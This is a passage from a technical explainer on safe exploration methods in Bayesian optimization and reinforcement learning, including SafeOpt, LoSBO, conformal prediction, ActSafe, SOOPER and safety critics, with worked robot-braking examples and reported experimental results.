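With $B$ set to the correct norm, no runs were unsafe, but nearly a third never started because the intervals were too wide to certify anything new. Doubling $B$ for extra safety kept more than two thirds from starting. An engineer whose robot won't move would be tempted to lower $B$ until it does.

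The mistake would be hard to notice at $B = 2.5$. In that row, the average rate of unsafe runs is 0.859%, below the 1% that $\delta$ allows, so a check that averaged over many functions would have missed the problem, even though the rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times the limit.

Real-β-SafeOpt therefore corrects the calculation, but the engineer still has to guess the same unknown number. Deliberately guessing high doesn't solve this because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what would count as a cautious guess for a quantity that nobody can relate to the machine.

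### A length-scale that is too long

The formula also assumes the kernel is right. Fiedler and colleagues tested this assumption with functions from the Matérn family of kernels, which allows rougher curves than the squared exponential. Their Gaussian process used the same family but with a length-scale four times too long, so it greatly overestimated how much the result at one setting reveals about distant settings. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs.

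The paper doesn't say which algorithm produced the violations, but they must have come from Real-β-SafeOpt. The only other method in the experiment, LoSBO, had a valid $L$ and noise bound, and its safe set doesn't use the Gaussian process. The reported average over all functions is also higher than the figure for the worst function, where 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) were unsafe. An average can't exceed the worst case, so one of the two numbers must be wrong or must count something else. Even 9.43% is over nine times what $\delta$ permits.

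The opposite error, a length-scale one fifth of the true one, made both algorithms explore less well. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length-scale made almost no difference, which suggests that the length-scale matters more. In practice, software often adjusts the length-scale as readings come in, and theory covering this is only starting to appear.

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, gave SafeOpt a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale three times too long. They set $B$ to the function's norm under the correct kernel and used noise-free safety readings. By the 25th test, more than 30% of the settings SafeOpt had tried were unsafe. This is a share of individual tests, whereas Fiedler and colleagues counted runs with at least one violation, so the percentages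 aren't comparable. In both experiments, a valid-looking $B$ did not prevent unsafe tests when the kernel was too smooth.

### Taking the Gaussian process out of the safety rule

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues prefer. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose which permitted setting to test, but decides what is permitted from the raw readings alone. After a reading $y_{t-1}$ at setting $x_{t-1}$, the new safe set is

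$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1},x) \ge h\}$$

where $E$ is the largest error that the sensor can make. If the robot reads a spare distance of 0.6 metres and $E$ is 0.1, the true distance is at least 0.5. With $L = 1$ and $h = 0$, every setting within 0.5 of the tested one is safe. That is essentially the whole proof, and its conclusion is certain, with no $\delta$. Neither the norm nor the kernel appears in it, so engineers can adjust $\beta$ freely to make the robot explore faster.

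On the functions behind the table above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final quality of 90.90%, the best of any version. How well it explored is a more useful result than the absence of unsafe runs, which was expected because the researchers calculated $L$ from the functions themselves. Nobody can do that when the function is unknown.

This approach therefore needs a valid $L$ and a valid $E$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that $L$ can come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and that practitioners have to judge this case by case. For the landing robot, $L$ can come from physics. Braking from speed $v$ at a deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which grows at a rate of $v/a$ as $v$ increases. If the robot never exceeds 2 m/s and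 its brakes always slow it by at least 2 m/s², that rate is at most 1, so $L = 1$ is enough.

A hard limit on sensor error can be more awkward. Bell-curve noise has no maximum, and a single rare error above $E$ can make LoSBO certify an unsafe setting. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that it will eventually find a good setting. Its inventors suspect it gets stuck on some functions, although they didn't find one in their tests.

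### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep the norm and estimate it. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) re-estimate it after every test. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates each one's norm and takes one of the largest as $B$. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can raise $B$ but never lower it. As the readings become denser, the random functions can vary less between readings, so the estimate gets tighter.

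The theorem shows that $B$ is at least the true norm with probability at least $1-\gamma$. This holds with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ allows for an unlucky draw of random functions. If $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are both 1%, the method needs about 660 random functions. With the same confidence, every test in the run is safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, which is about 98% if $\delta$ is also 1%. Tokmak and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright, and report better safety and performance than existing methods.

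All this assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The designer makes the random functions by choosing how many bumps they have and how tall the bumps can be. If the machine's safety drops more abruptly than the random functions do, the true function's norm will be outside their usual range and the estimate will be too low. The algorithm also uses $B$ in place of $L$ to limit how far the safe set can grow, so a low estimate makes the intervals too narrow and the steps too long. Instead of guessing a single number, the designer has to guess what kind of function the machine has, and still has to choose the kernel.

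### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the width of an interval. In the offline form, engineers first collect cases with known answers that the model hasn't trained on. Suppose they have 99 measured braking distances. They compare each with the model's prediction, sort the errors by size, and put a margin equal to the 90th smallest error around the next prediction.

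If the next case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true distance. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the norm, the length-scale or the shape of the function. It holds even if the model is bad, though the intervals are then wide.

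The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. An exploring agent breaks this condition by deliberately going to settings unlike those it has tried. For example, errors measured at low speeds may be a poor guide to errors at high speeds.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use an online form, which adjusts the intervals after each observed result. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the rest of SafeOpt and replaces the fixed schedule for $\beta$ with a running score:

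$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha')$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The designer will tolerate a share $\alpha$ of unsafe tests, and $\alpha'$ is a little below $\alpha$. An unsafe test raises the score and a safe one lowers it. A score of 0.95 gives $\beta = 1.96$, because 95% of a bell curve's mass lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. A score of 1 or more makes $\beta$ infinite, and the robot can then use only the settings known to be safe at the start.

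In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 50 rounds, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\eta = 2$. If the score starts at zero, $\alpha'$ is about 0.28, and a single unsafe test in the first round has the following effect.

| Situation | Score | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the unsafe test | 1.45 | infinite |
| One safe test later | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Two safe tests later | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Three safe tests later | below 0 | 0 |

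When $\beta$ is 0, the robot may try any setting whose predicted value meets the threshold, with no margin for uncertainty. The method is designed to allow this. It guarantees that no more than 30% of the tests are unsafe, whatever the safety function, and it lets the robot reach that limit, which is 15 unsafe tests out of 50.

In the experiment with the length-scale three times too long, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% limit throughout and found better settings than SafeOpt. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the film recommendation test, counting any film the user had rated below 4 as unsafe. Nobody could know the norm of a user's taste, so they set $B = 3$ for SafeOpt. SafeOpt then recommended unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each limit they set.

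Tolerating a certain rate of violations makes sense when the harm is a bad film recommendation. The method can't guarantee zero violations, so it is unsuitable for a robot near a staircase. It also needs feedback after every test on whether the setting was safe, so the robot has to survive its mistakes and a person or system has to recognise them. If that feedback is noisy, the designer also needs a bound on the noise, or a set of noise samples from which to estimate one.

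### An input that the model doesn't have

All of these repairs correct the width of an interval over the inputs the designer chose, and none of them can add an input. Suppose the robot's only input is its speed setting, and all its tests were on a dry floor. At a setting of 0.6, it stops with 0.5 metres to spare. On a wet floor it would need another 0.8 metres to stop, and would go over the edge. The model has a single entry for 0.6 that covers both floors, and every dry reading narrows the interval there.

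LoSBO has the same problem. It treats the distance between 0.6 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one as zero, so it allows for no difference between them beyond the sensor error $E$. An engineer who already knew the effect of water could increase $E$ by 0.8 to account for it, but then a reading of 0.5 would not certify any setting as safe, including the one that produced it.

Conformal prediction responds to errors, but only through the same inputs. If one run in ten takes place on a wet floor, a 90% interval can be correct on every dry run, wrong on every wet one and still meet its guarantee. The online version would detect the falls, if the robot survived them, and return to its starting settings. The proof assumes those settings are safe, but the engineers had tested them only on a dry floor.

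## Learned models that assume the worst about danger

SafeOpt learns a single function, which gives the safety of each setting. An agent that moves through the world has a harder problem, because an action is often dangerous because of what follows it. Suppose the landing robot is rolling towards the stairs at 2 m/s, half a metre from the edge. It hasn't fallen yet, but if its brakes slow it by 2 m/s², it needs a metre to stop, so it will fall whatever it does next. The robot needs a model of how the world responds to its actions to avoid getting into that position. SafeMDP assumes that the agent already knows the outcome of every move. Other methods learn the model from experience and put the confidence intervals around its predictions.

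### Stable regions and disagreeing networks

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as stability. Its method uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the controller makes $v$ fall at every step from every state below a certain height, a system that starts below that height stays below it. Because the true dynamics are unknown, the algorithm requires $v$ to fall for every next state that is plausible under a Gaussian process model. The agent tries actions inside the region where this holds, the new data narrow the range of plausible next states, and the provably stable region grows. Wendl and colleagues point out that the method needs someone to reset the system at every time step and has to divide the state space into a grid, which becomes unmanageable with more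 than a few dimensions.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, computed intervals for whole predicted trajectories. They also required each plan to end in a known safe region, so the agent always has a safe action at the next step.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn et al., 2017) offered no proof. It used several neural networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data, to predict the chance of a collision. Disagreement among them raised the estimated penalty for driving fast, so the robot slowed down in unfamiliar surroundings. The robot still had to hit things to learn, but it did so at low speed.

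### The recipe

Current methods combine these ideas. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, give a version that shows the steps clearly:

1. The designer supplies at least one policy that is already safe.
2. The algorithm fits a probabilistic model to all the data so far. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives a predicted next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The model can be a Gaussian process or an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained for the same job, whose spread of predictions serves as $\sigma_n$.
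3. The algorithm treats as plausible every function $f$ that stays within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the prediction:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\}$$

4. It rules out every policy that would be too dangerous under the worst plausible model.
5. From the remaining policies, it picks the one that promises the most information or reward under the best plausible model.
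6. The agent runs that policy, and the algorithm goes back to step 2 with the new data.

Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the edge, and the model predicts that a burst of speed will carry it 0.6 metres, with $\sigma = 0.1$. With $\beta = 2$, it could travel from 0.4 to 0.8 metres, so the safety check uses 0.8. In step 5, the algorithm may use 0.4 if that gives the burst a higher predicted reward. As in SafeOpt, this optimism can at worst waste a trial, because the safety check comes first.

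### Where the proof needs calibration

Let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if the world behaves like $f$, let $f^*$ be the true dynamics, and let $d$ be the cost budget. The safety argument is then one line:

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \;\le\; d$$

The algorithm enforces the second inequality by ruling out dangerous policies. The first holds if $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}_n$, which is the calibration condition, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. If the true dynamics fall outside the interval at even one place the policy visits, the maximum may be lower than the true cost, and the proof no longer applies. The safety proof uses assumptions about kernels and norms mainly to establish that $f^*$ is in the set.

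Small errors also matter more here than in SafeOpt, because each step of a plan starts from wherever the previous one ended. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, bound the gap between the planned and actual positions after $h$ steps by

$$(\varepsilon + w)(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{h-1})$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's error in one step, $w$ is the largest possible noise, and $L$ measures how much the system magnifies a small difference in its state from one step to the next. If $\varepsilon + w$ is 5 centimetres, the gap after ten steps is at most 22 centimetres for $L = 0.8$ and 50 centimetres for $L = 1$. For $L = 1.5$ it can reach 5.7 metres, and a plan that has to be safe anywhere within 5.7 metres is unlikely to exist in a house.

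### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue reward

ActSafe works in separate episodes and has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores its task and picks, from the policies that pass the safety check, the one whose path is expected to go through the most uncertain parts of the model. Like SafeOpt's expanders, this stage provides the data needed to certify more policies. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward.

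A theorem by As and colleagues shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget, and the final policy is nearly the best the agent could safely have reached. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. That number is too large to use for planning an experiment, but it shows that the exploration stage ends.

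In the tests closest to the theory, the model was a Gaussian process and each run lasted ten episodes. One task was to learn about a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit. In the other, a cart with a pole hinged to it had to stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe violated neither constraint, but its caution lowered its final score. Violations did occur with a version that planned using only the mean prediction, and with OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint. The comparison with the mean-only version is good evidence that pessimism makes exploration safer, because the two versions differ only in their pessimism.

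Gaussian processes work poorly with camera images, so As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks instead. They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25. For the first 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, the agent could collect data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers compare this period to supervised practice, and they consider it impractical to ensure safety with randomly initialised networks and no other prior knowledge.

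After that, ActSafe exceeded the safety budget far less than three other algorithms when reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of the three, but had a much lower safety cost. In harder versions of the tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe went over budget once, in the goal task, and earned much more reward than a version of itself that only pursued reward.

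Caution even sped up learning in one test. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after a million steps of exploration, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX was slower, according to As and colleagues, because it also spent time exploring unsafe states, which were useless for the task.

### SOOPER: keep enough budget for the fallback

In Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, the initial safe policy also serves as a fallback policy throughout learning. It is a conservative policy that the designer has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the algorithm computes

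$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t, a_t)$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. If the total is below $d$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 1, the robot has used up 0.4, and discounting is negligible. A fast turn followed by the fallback policy has a predicted cost of 0.3. On familiar ground, uncertainty adds 0.2, and the total of 0.9 is within budget. In a less familiar room, uncertainty adds 0.5, which brings the total to 1.2, so the robot skips the turn and follows the fallback policy.

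The proof proceeds step by step. Each permitted action leaves enough of the budget for the fallback policy to finish the episode under any plausible model, so the robot can still switch to it safely at the next step. The proof requires the fallback policy to be safe at the start under every plausible model. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the fallback policy uses no more of the budget than the best policy for the task would, which is a strong assumption for a policy trained in an imperfect simulator.

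The agent practises inside its learned model. A practice episode ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the fallback when it can do better safely. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER pursues reward from the start, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and a theorem bounds the total reward it loses while learning.

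Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with fallback policies from simulators whose physics differed from the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little to the total, and the car could meet the limit without avoiding every collision.

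### Learning without restarts

ActSafe and SOOPER start each episode afresh. A drone learning about air currents in flight can't do that, and Prajapat and colleagues designed the SageDynX algorithm for a single unbroken run. Each plan must, under every plausible model, respect the limits and end in a region where a known controller can keep the drone safe. The plan must also, under at least one of those models, pass through a state where the predictions are very uncertain.

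The drone may never reach that state, because its dynamics are unknown. SafeOpt doesn't have this problem, since an engineer can choose the setting to test directly. Prajapat and colleagues show that the drone learns something either way. If it flies close to the predicted path, it takes a measurement in or near the uncertain state. If it strays further than the compounded error allows, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the drone has collected data there. It can then replan in mid-air if a safe route back still exists.

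The guarantee is stricter than those of ActSafe and SOOPER, which limit only the expected cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state and control input stays within its limits for the whole run. To get this guarantee, the designer must supply a hard limit on the noise and a valid $\beta$. The formula for $\beta$ is essentially the one that Fiedler and colleagues examined, with a separate norm bound for each component of the state. Even one such bound is hard to justify, and an engineer would need six for the simulated drone in the experiments because its state has six components.

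Prajapat and colleagues simulated ten runs of the drone following a heart-shaped path and ten of a car following a racing line. They compared SageDynX with a controller that didn't learn and one that explored before performing the task. SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of theirs. These figures measure path tracking, so they support the claim about efficient learning more than the one about safety.

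### Feasible zones and the limits of exploration

The robot moving too fast to stop hasn't broken a constraint yet, but it has no safe action left. To exclude such cases, Yang and colleagues define a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions. Every state in the zone obeys the constraints, and every next state the model allows has at least one action that is also in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone therefore always has a safe action.

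Their algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), finds the largest such zone by giving each pair a danger value $G$. The value is 1 for a state that already breaks a constraint. For any other state $x$ and action $u$,

$$G(x,u) = \gamma \max_{x' \in \hat f(x,u)} \; \min_{u'} \; G(x',u')$$

where $\hat f(x,u)$ is the set of next states that the model allows. The maximum picks the worst of these, and the minimum picks the agent's best response. A pair from which the worst case leads to a violation after $N$ steps gets the value $\gamma^N$, and a pair from which the agent can always avoid one gets 0. The pairs with value 0 make up the zone.

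SEE explores all of this zone. It then uses the data and a Lipschitz limit $L$ to rule out some of the next states that the model had allowed outside the zone. With fewer possibilities to guard against, the largest feasible zone grows, and the algorithm repeats both steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration. They also prove that some continuity assumption is necessary, because all the data come from inside the zone and nothing about the outside could be inferred from them without one.

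The equilibrium can cover much less than the true feasible zone. Yang and colleagues ran SEE on three simulated tasks without any violations and measured how much of that zone it found.

| Task | Assumed $L$ | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Point moving along a line | 1.73 (true value) | 100% |
| Point moving along a line | 1.90 | 100% |
| Point moving along a line | 2.00 | 1.08% |
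| Pendulum | 3.00 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle steering round an obstacle | 3.00 | 95.78% |

For the moving point, the method found everything with $L$ at 1.90 and almost nothing with $L$ at 2.00. An engineer who doesn't know $L$ will want to guess high, but the table shows that even a small increase can stop exploration.

The absence of violations is less informative. In the moving-point task, for example, Yang and colleagues built each initial set of possible next states around the true one, so the model was calibrated by construction. They note that even with an uncalibrated model, the agent remains safe if the worst next state the model allows is at least as dangerous as the real one. Only errors that make an action look safer than it is threaten safety, so a model that always overestimates how far the robot slides will never send it over the edge.

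### What supports calibration for neural networks

The formula for $\beta$ in a Gaussian process, which includes a number someone has to guess, has no counterpart for an ensemble of neural networks. In the image version of ActSafe, the plausible set contains only the networks in the ensemble, and the true dynamics will almost never match one of them exactly. To account for the difference, the algorithm adds a penalty of $\lambda\sigma$ to the predicted cost of each step, where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among the networks and $\lambda$ is a parameter that As and colleagues tune.

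Wendl and colleagues do derive a value of $\lambda$ for their theorem:

$$\lambda = \bar C \, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{(1 + \sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of state components, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is at least the largest possible cost of one step. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four components, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}} = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of every step, while the budget in ActSafe's navigation tasks was 25 for a thousand steps. A robot with this penalty would hardly ever leave its fallback policy. In practice, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune. When Wendl and colleagues tried different values on a cart-pole task, larger ones kept the cost within budget more consistently but gave lower rewards.

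They write that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice, but their experiments measure rewards and costs. Neither they nor As and colleagues report how often the true next state fell inside the ensemble's intervals, which is what the calibration condition concerns. Good calibration would keep the cost within budget, but so would a very conservative fallback policy or a large $\lambda$. The results are therefore decent evidence that the whole system works on these tasks, but weak evidence that $\sigma$ is right.

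In a more relevant test, As and colleagues let ActSafe learn in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps and then changed the strength of the motors or the damping of the floor. The agent adapted safely with pessimism, while versions without it didn't always stay within the safety budget. This suggests that the disagreement penalty helped protect the agent when its model was out of date, although a fixed safety margin, which they didn't test, might have worked as well.

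The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose five networks learn the robot's braking distance from runs at up to 1 m/s. The true distance is $v^2/4$, which is 0.25 metres at 1 m/s and 1 metre at 2 m/s. Many common networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond their data, and the curve's slope near 1 m/s is 0.5, so at 2 m/s the five might predict 0.71, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79 metres. Their standard deviation is about 0.03, so with $\beta = 2$ the worst-case estimate is 0.81 metres. The robot would stop 19 centimetres past the point it planned for, and $\beta$ would have to be about 9 for the estimate to reach the true distance. The networks agree because they share the same data and extrapolate in the same way.

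Both groups suggest recalibrating the networks with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which adjusts the networks' confidence to match their errors on data with known outcomes. Like offline conformal prediction, however, this method has no data for speeds the robot hasn't tried.

More data would correct the braking estimate, but not an error that comes from the features. In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on images of the cart-pole. An image encoder they had trained beforehand compressed the images, and the dynamics model learned from the result. The agent stayed within budget, but the safety rule in that task depends only on the cart's position, which the images show. Every network in such an ensemble gets its information from the same encoder. If the encoder discarded the sheen of a wet floor, none of the networks could detect the water, any more than the earlier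 model could from the robot's speed alone. More data would just make the networks agree more closely.

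## Cost budgets and safety critics

ActSafe and SOOPER check a policy against a learned model of the world before the agent runs it. Many other methods have no such model. The agent acts, records the harm that follows, and adjusts its policy until the average harm is within a budget. This is simpler, but the agent has very little information to guide it before its first accident.

### A price on harm

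In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$. The agent has to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode, and $J_c(\pi)$ and $d$ are, as in ActSafe, the expected total cost and the budget. The usual approach turns the limit into a price. The agent learns from the combined score $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the price of violating the constraint. The algorithm keeps adjusting that price as experience comes in:

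$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises when the agent goes over budget and falls when it stays under.

Suppose the landing robot can take a short cut along the edge of the stairs, which earns an average reward of 10 but leads to a crash in one episode out of five. A longer route earns 8 and never leads to a crash. The budget is 0.1 crashes per episode. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per crash, the short cut is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$, so the robot prefers it until $\lambda$ reaches 10. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size $\alpha$ is 1, each episode on the short cut raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 on average. The robot therefore crashes about 20 times over about 100 episodes before the penalty changes its behaviour.

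The best policy within the budget takes the short cut half the time and the longer route the other half, for an average reward of 9 and exactly 0.1 crashes per episode. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that optimal policies for these problems may have to mix actions at random in this way. Whenever taking more risk increases reward, an algorithm that works perfectly will use the whole budget, which here means about 100 crashes over 1,000 episodes.

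A much smaller budget is harder to check because there are fewer crashes to count. If the limit is one crash per 1,000 episodes, the robot would need about 3,000 episodes without a crash for 95% confidence that it complies. With a budget of zero, the penalty on crashes can rise but never fall, so each crash makes the robot permanently more cautious.

### Critics that veto actions

A price changes behaviour only gradually, through training. A safety critic can step in before a single action. It is a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the harm that will follow. In the version of Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, the critic's estimate satisfies

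$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The policy may not choose any action whose estimate is above a threshold $\epsilon$, and it picks among the rest in the usual proportions.

An action that leads to certain failure in $N$ steps gets the value $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall three steps away scores 0.73, but one 22 steps away scores just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow it. This does no harm if the robot can still turn round after taking the action, but if it is already sliding down a ramp, the veto comes too late to prevent the fall.

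The formula also shows that the critic has to learn from the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. A failure sets the value of the final state to 1, and training passes that value back to the actions that led there. Until the robot has fallen at least once, every recorded $I(s)$ is 0, so a critic that outputs 0 for everything fits the data perfectly and vetoes nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues accept that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", so they first train the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a robot moving slowly. They then use it to restrict the agent on the real task. If the critic learned from an agent acting at random, it would rate careful actions as dangerous because of the reckless ones that followed. They therefore train the critic on behaviour that it has already filtered.

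How well such practice carries over can vary a lot. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent hands control to a pre-trained safety policy when it detects danger. With one safety policy, the agent made no mistakes in three runs, but with the worst it made more than 25. On a cart-pole task, every mistake happened after the safety policy took over, because the switch came too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed sharply, which suggests that practice had barely covered those states.

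### Erring on the side of danger

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic during the task and biased it towards overestimating danger. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If the critic rejects an action, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. If the critic rejects them all, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

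In five simulated robot tasks, biasing the safety critic towards caution cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible when the agent learns only from its own experience and the only safety signal is failure itself. Even when they set the permitted failure rate to zero, there were "quite a few failures", because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate dropped below the specified limits after about 500 episodes. The bias therefore makes better use of each failure, but the critic still needs some failures to learn from.

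### When early failures teach too much

Early accidents can also make an agent too cautious to learn its task. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, using a small grid-world island where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. An agent that received only an image of the grid soon rated every position as bad and ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, the agent explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

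Outside toy problems, that distance isn't given, so the method learns a substitute. After each episode, it labels every state the agent passed through with the number of steps until something went wrong. A network learns to predict the probability of each number, for instance a 60% chance of harm in one step and 30% in two. The policy receives this prediction as extra input. This lets it treat the edge of the water differently from the middle of the island, but doesn't forbid any action, as a critic's veto would.

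Mani and colleagues added the prediction to six existing algorithms and give detailed figures for four. In a task where a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, drops during training fell by between 20% and 31% across the four. For constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that limits the expected cost of each policy update, drops fell from 6,667 to 4,797 and the final reward rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, total collision cost fell by between 3% and 26% across the same four algorithms. With constrained policy optimisation, the share of successful drives rose from 9% to 47%, although that figure varied widely between runs.

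The extra input improves both safety and performance, but there were still 4,797 failures. The network also has to learn from accidents, and it rates a state as safe when disaster is unavoidable but still many steps away. Because it works from the agent's own observation, it can't detect a hazard that the observation leaves out.

### Exploring up to the limit

Algorithms that reuse old data need fewer trials, which should mean fewer accidents. However, they often explore by leaning towards actions with optimistic reward estimates, which can lead the agent into danger. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that still explores optimistically but constrains this exploration with a cost budget.

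At each step the algorithm starts from the policy's usual action and shifts it in the direction that promises more reward. Where the predicted cost is already over budget, it first removes any part of the shift that would raise cost or lower reward. It then limits the length of the shift to

$$\eta^* = \min\left(\eta,\; \frac{d - \hat Q_c}{g}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the longest shift allowed, $\hat Q_c$ is the predicted cost of the usual action, and $g$ is the rise in predicted cost per unit of shift. If the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 6 and each unit adds 8, the agent may shift by at most half a unit. If the predicted cost is over budget and the shift would raise it, the agent doesn't shift at all.

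Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in a driving simulator with three scenarios: overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction. The table shows combined results for all three and compares COX-Q with CAL, a method with cautious cost estimates, and with a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically but doesn't enforce the budget while collecting data. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

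| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and its final policy was slightly safer and far less hesitant. CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but more collisions afterwards. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so the small differences could be luck.

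These figures don't show whether COX-Q can keep to a budget. Each collision had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows roughly one collision in 1,000 drives. The researchers chose a limit that the car would exceed throughout training, to test how the algorithm handles conflicts between reward and cost. Tests on four simulated walking robots with a speed limit provide better evidence. Their costs during training stayed near or below the budget, especially in the middle and late phases.

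In navigation tasks with rare hazards, the critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agent went over budget. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, not the exploration rule, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. They say the study's major limitation is the reliability of its uncertainty estimates. The critics learn from highly correlated signals, so they may agree even in unfamiliar situations, much as the five braking models did.

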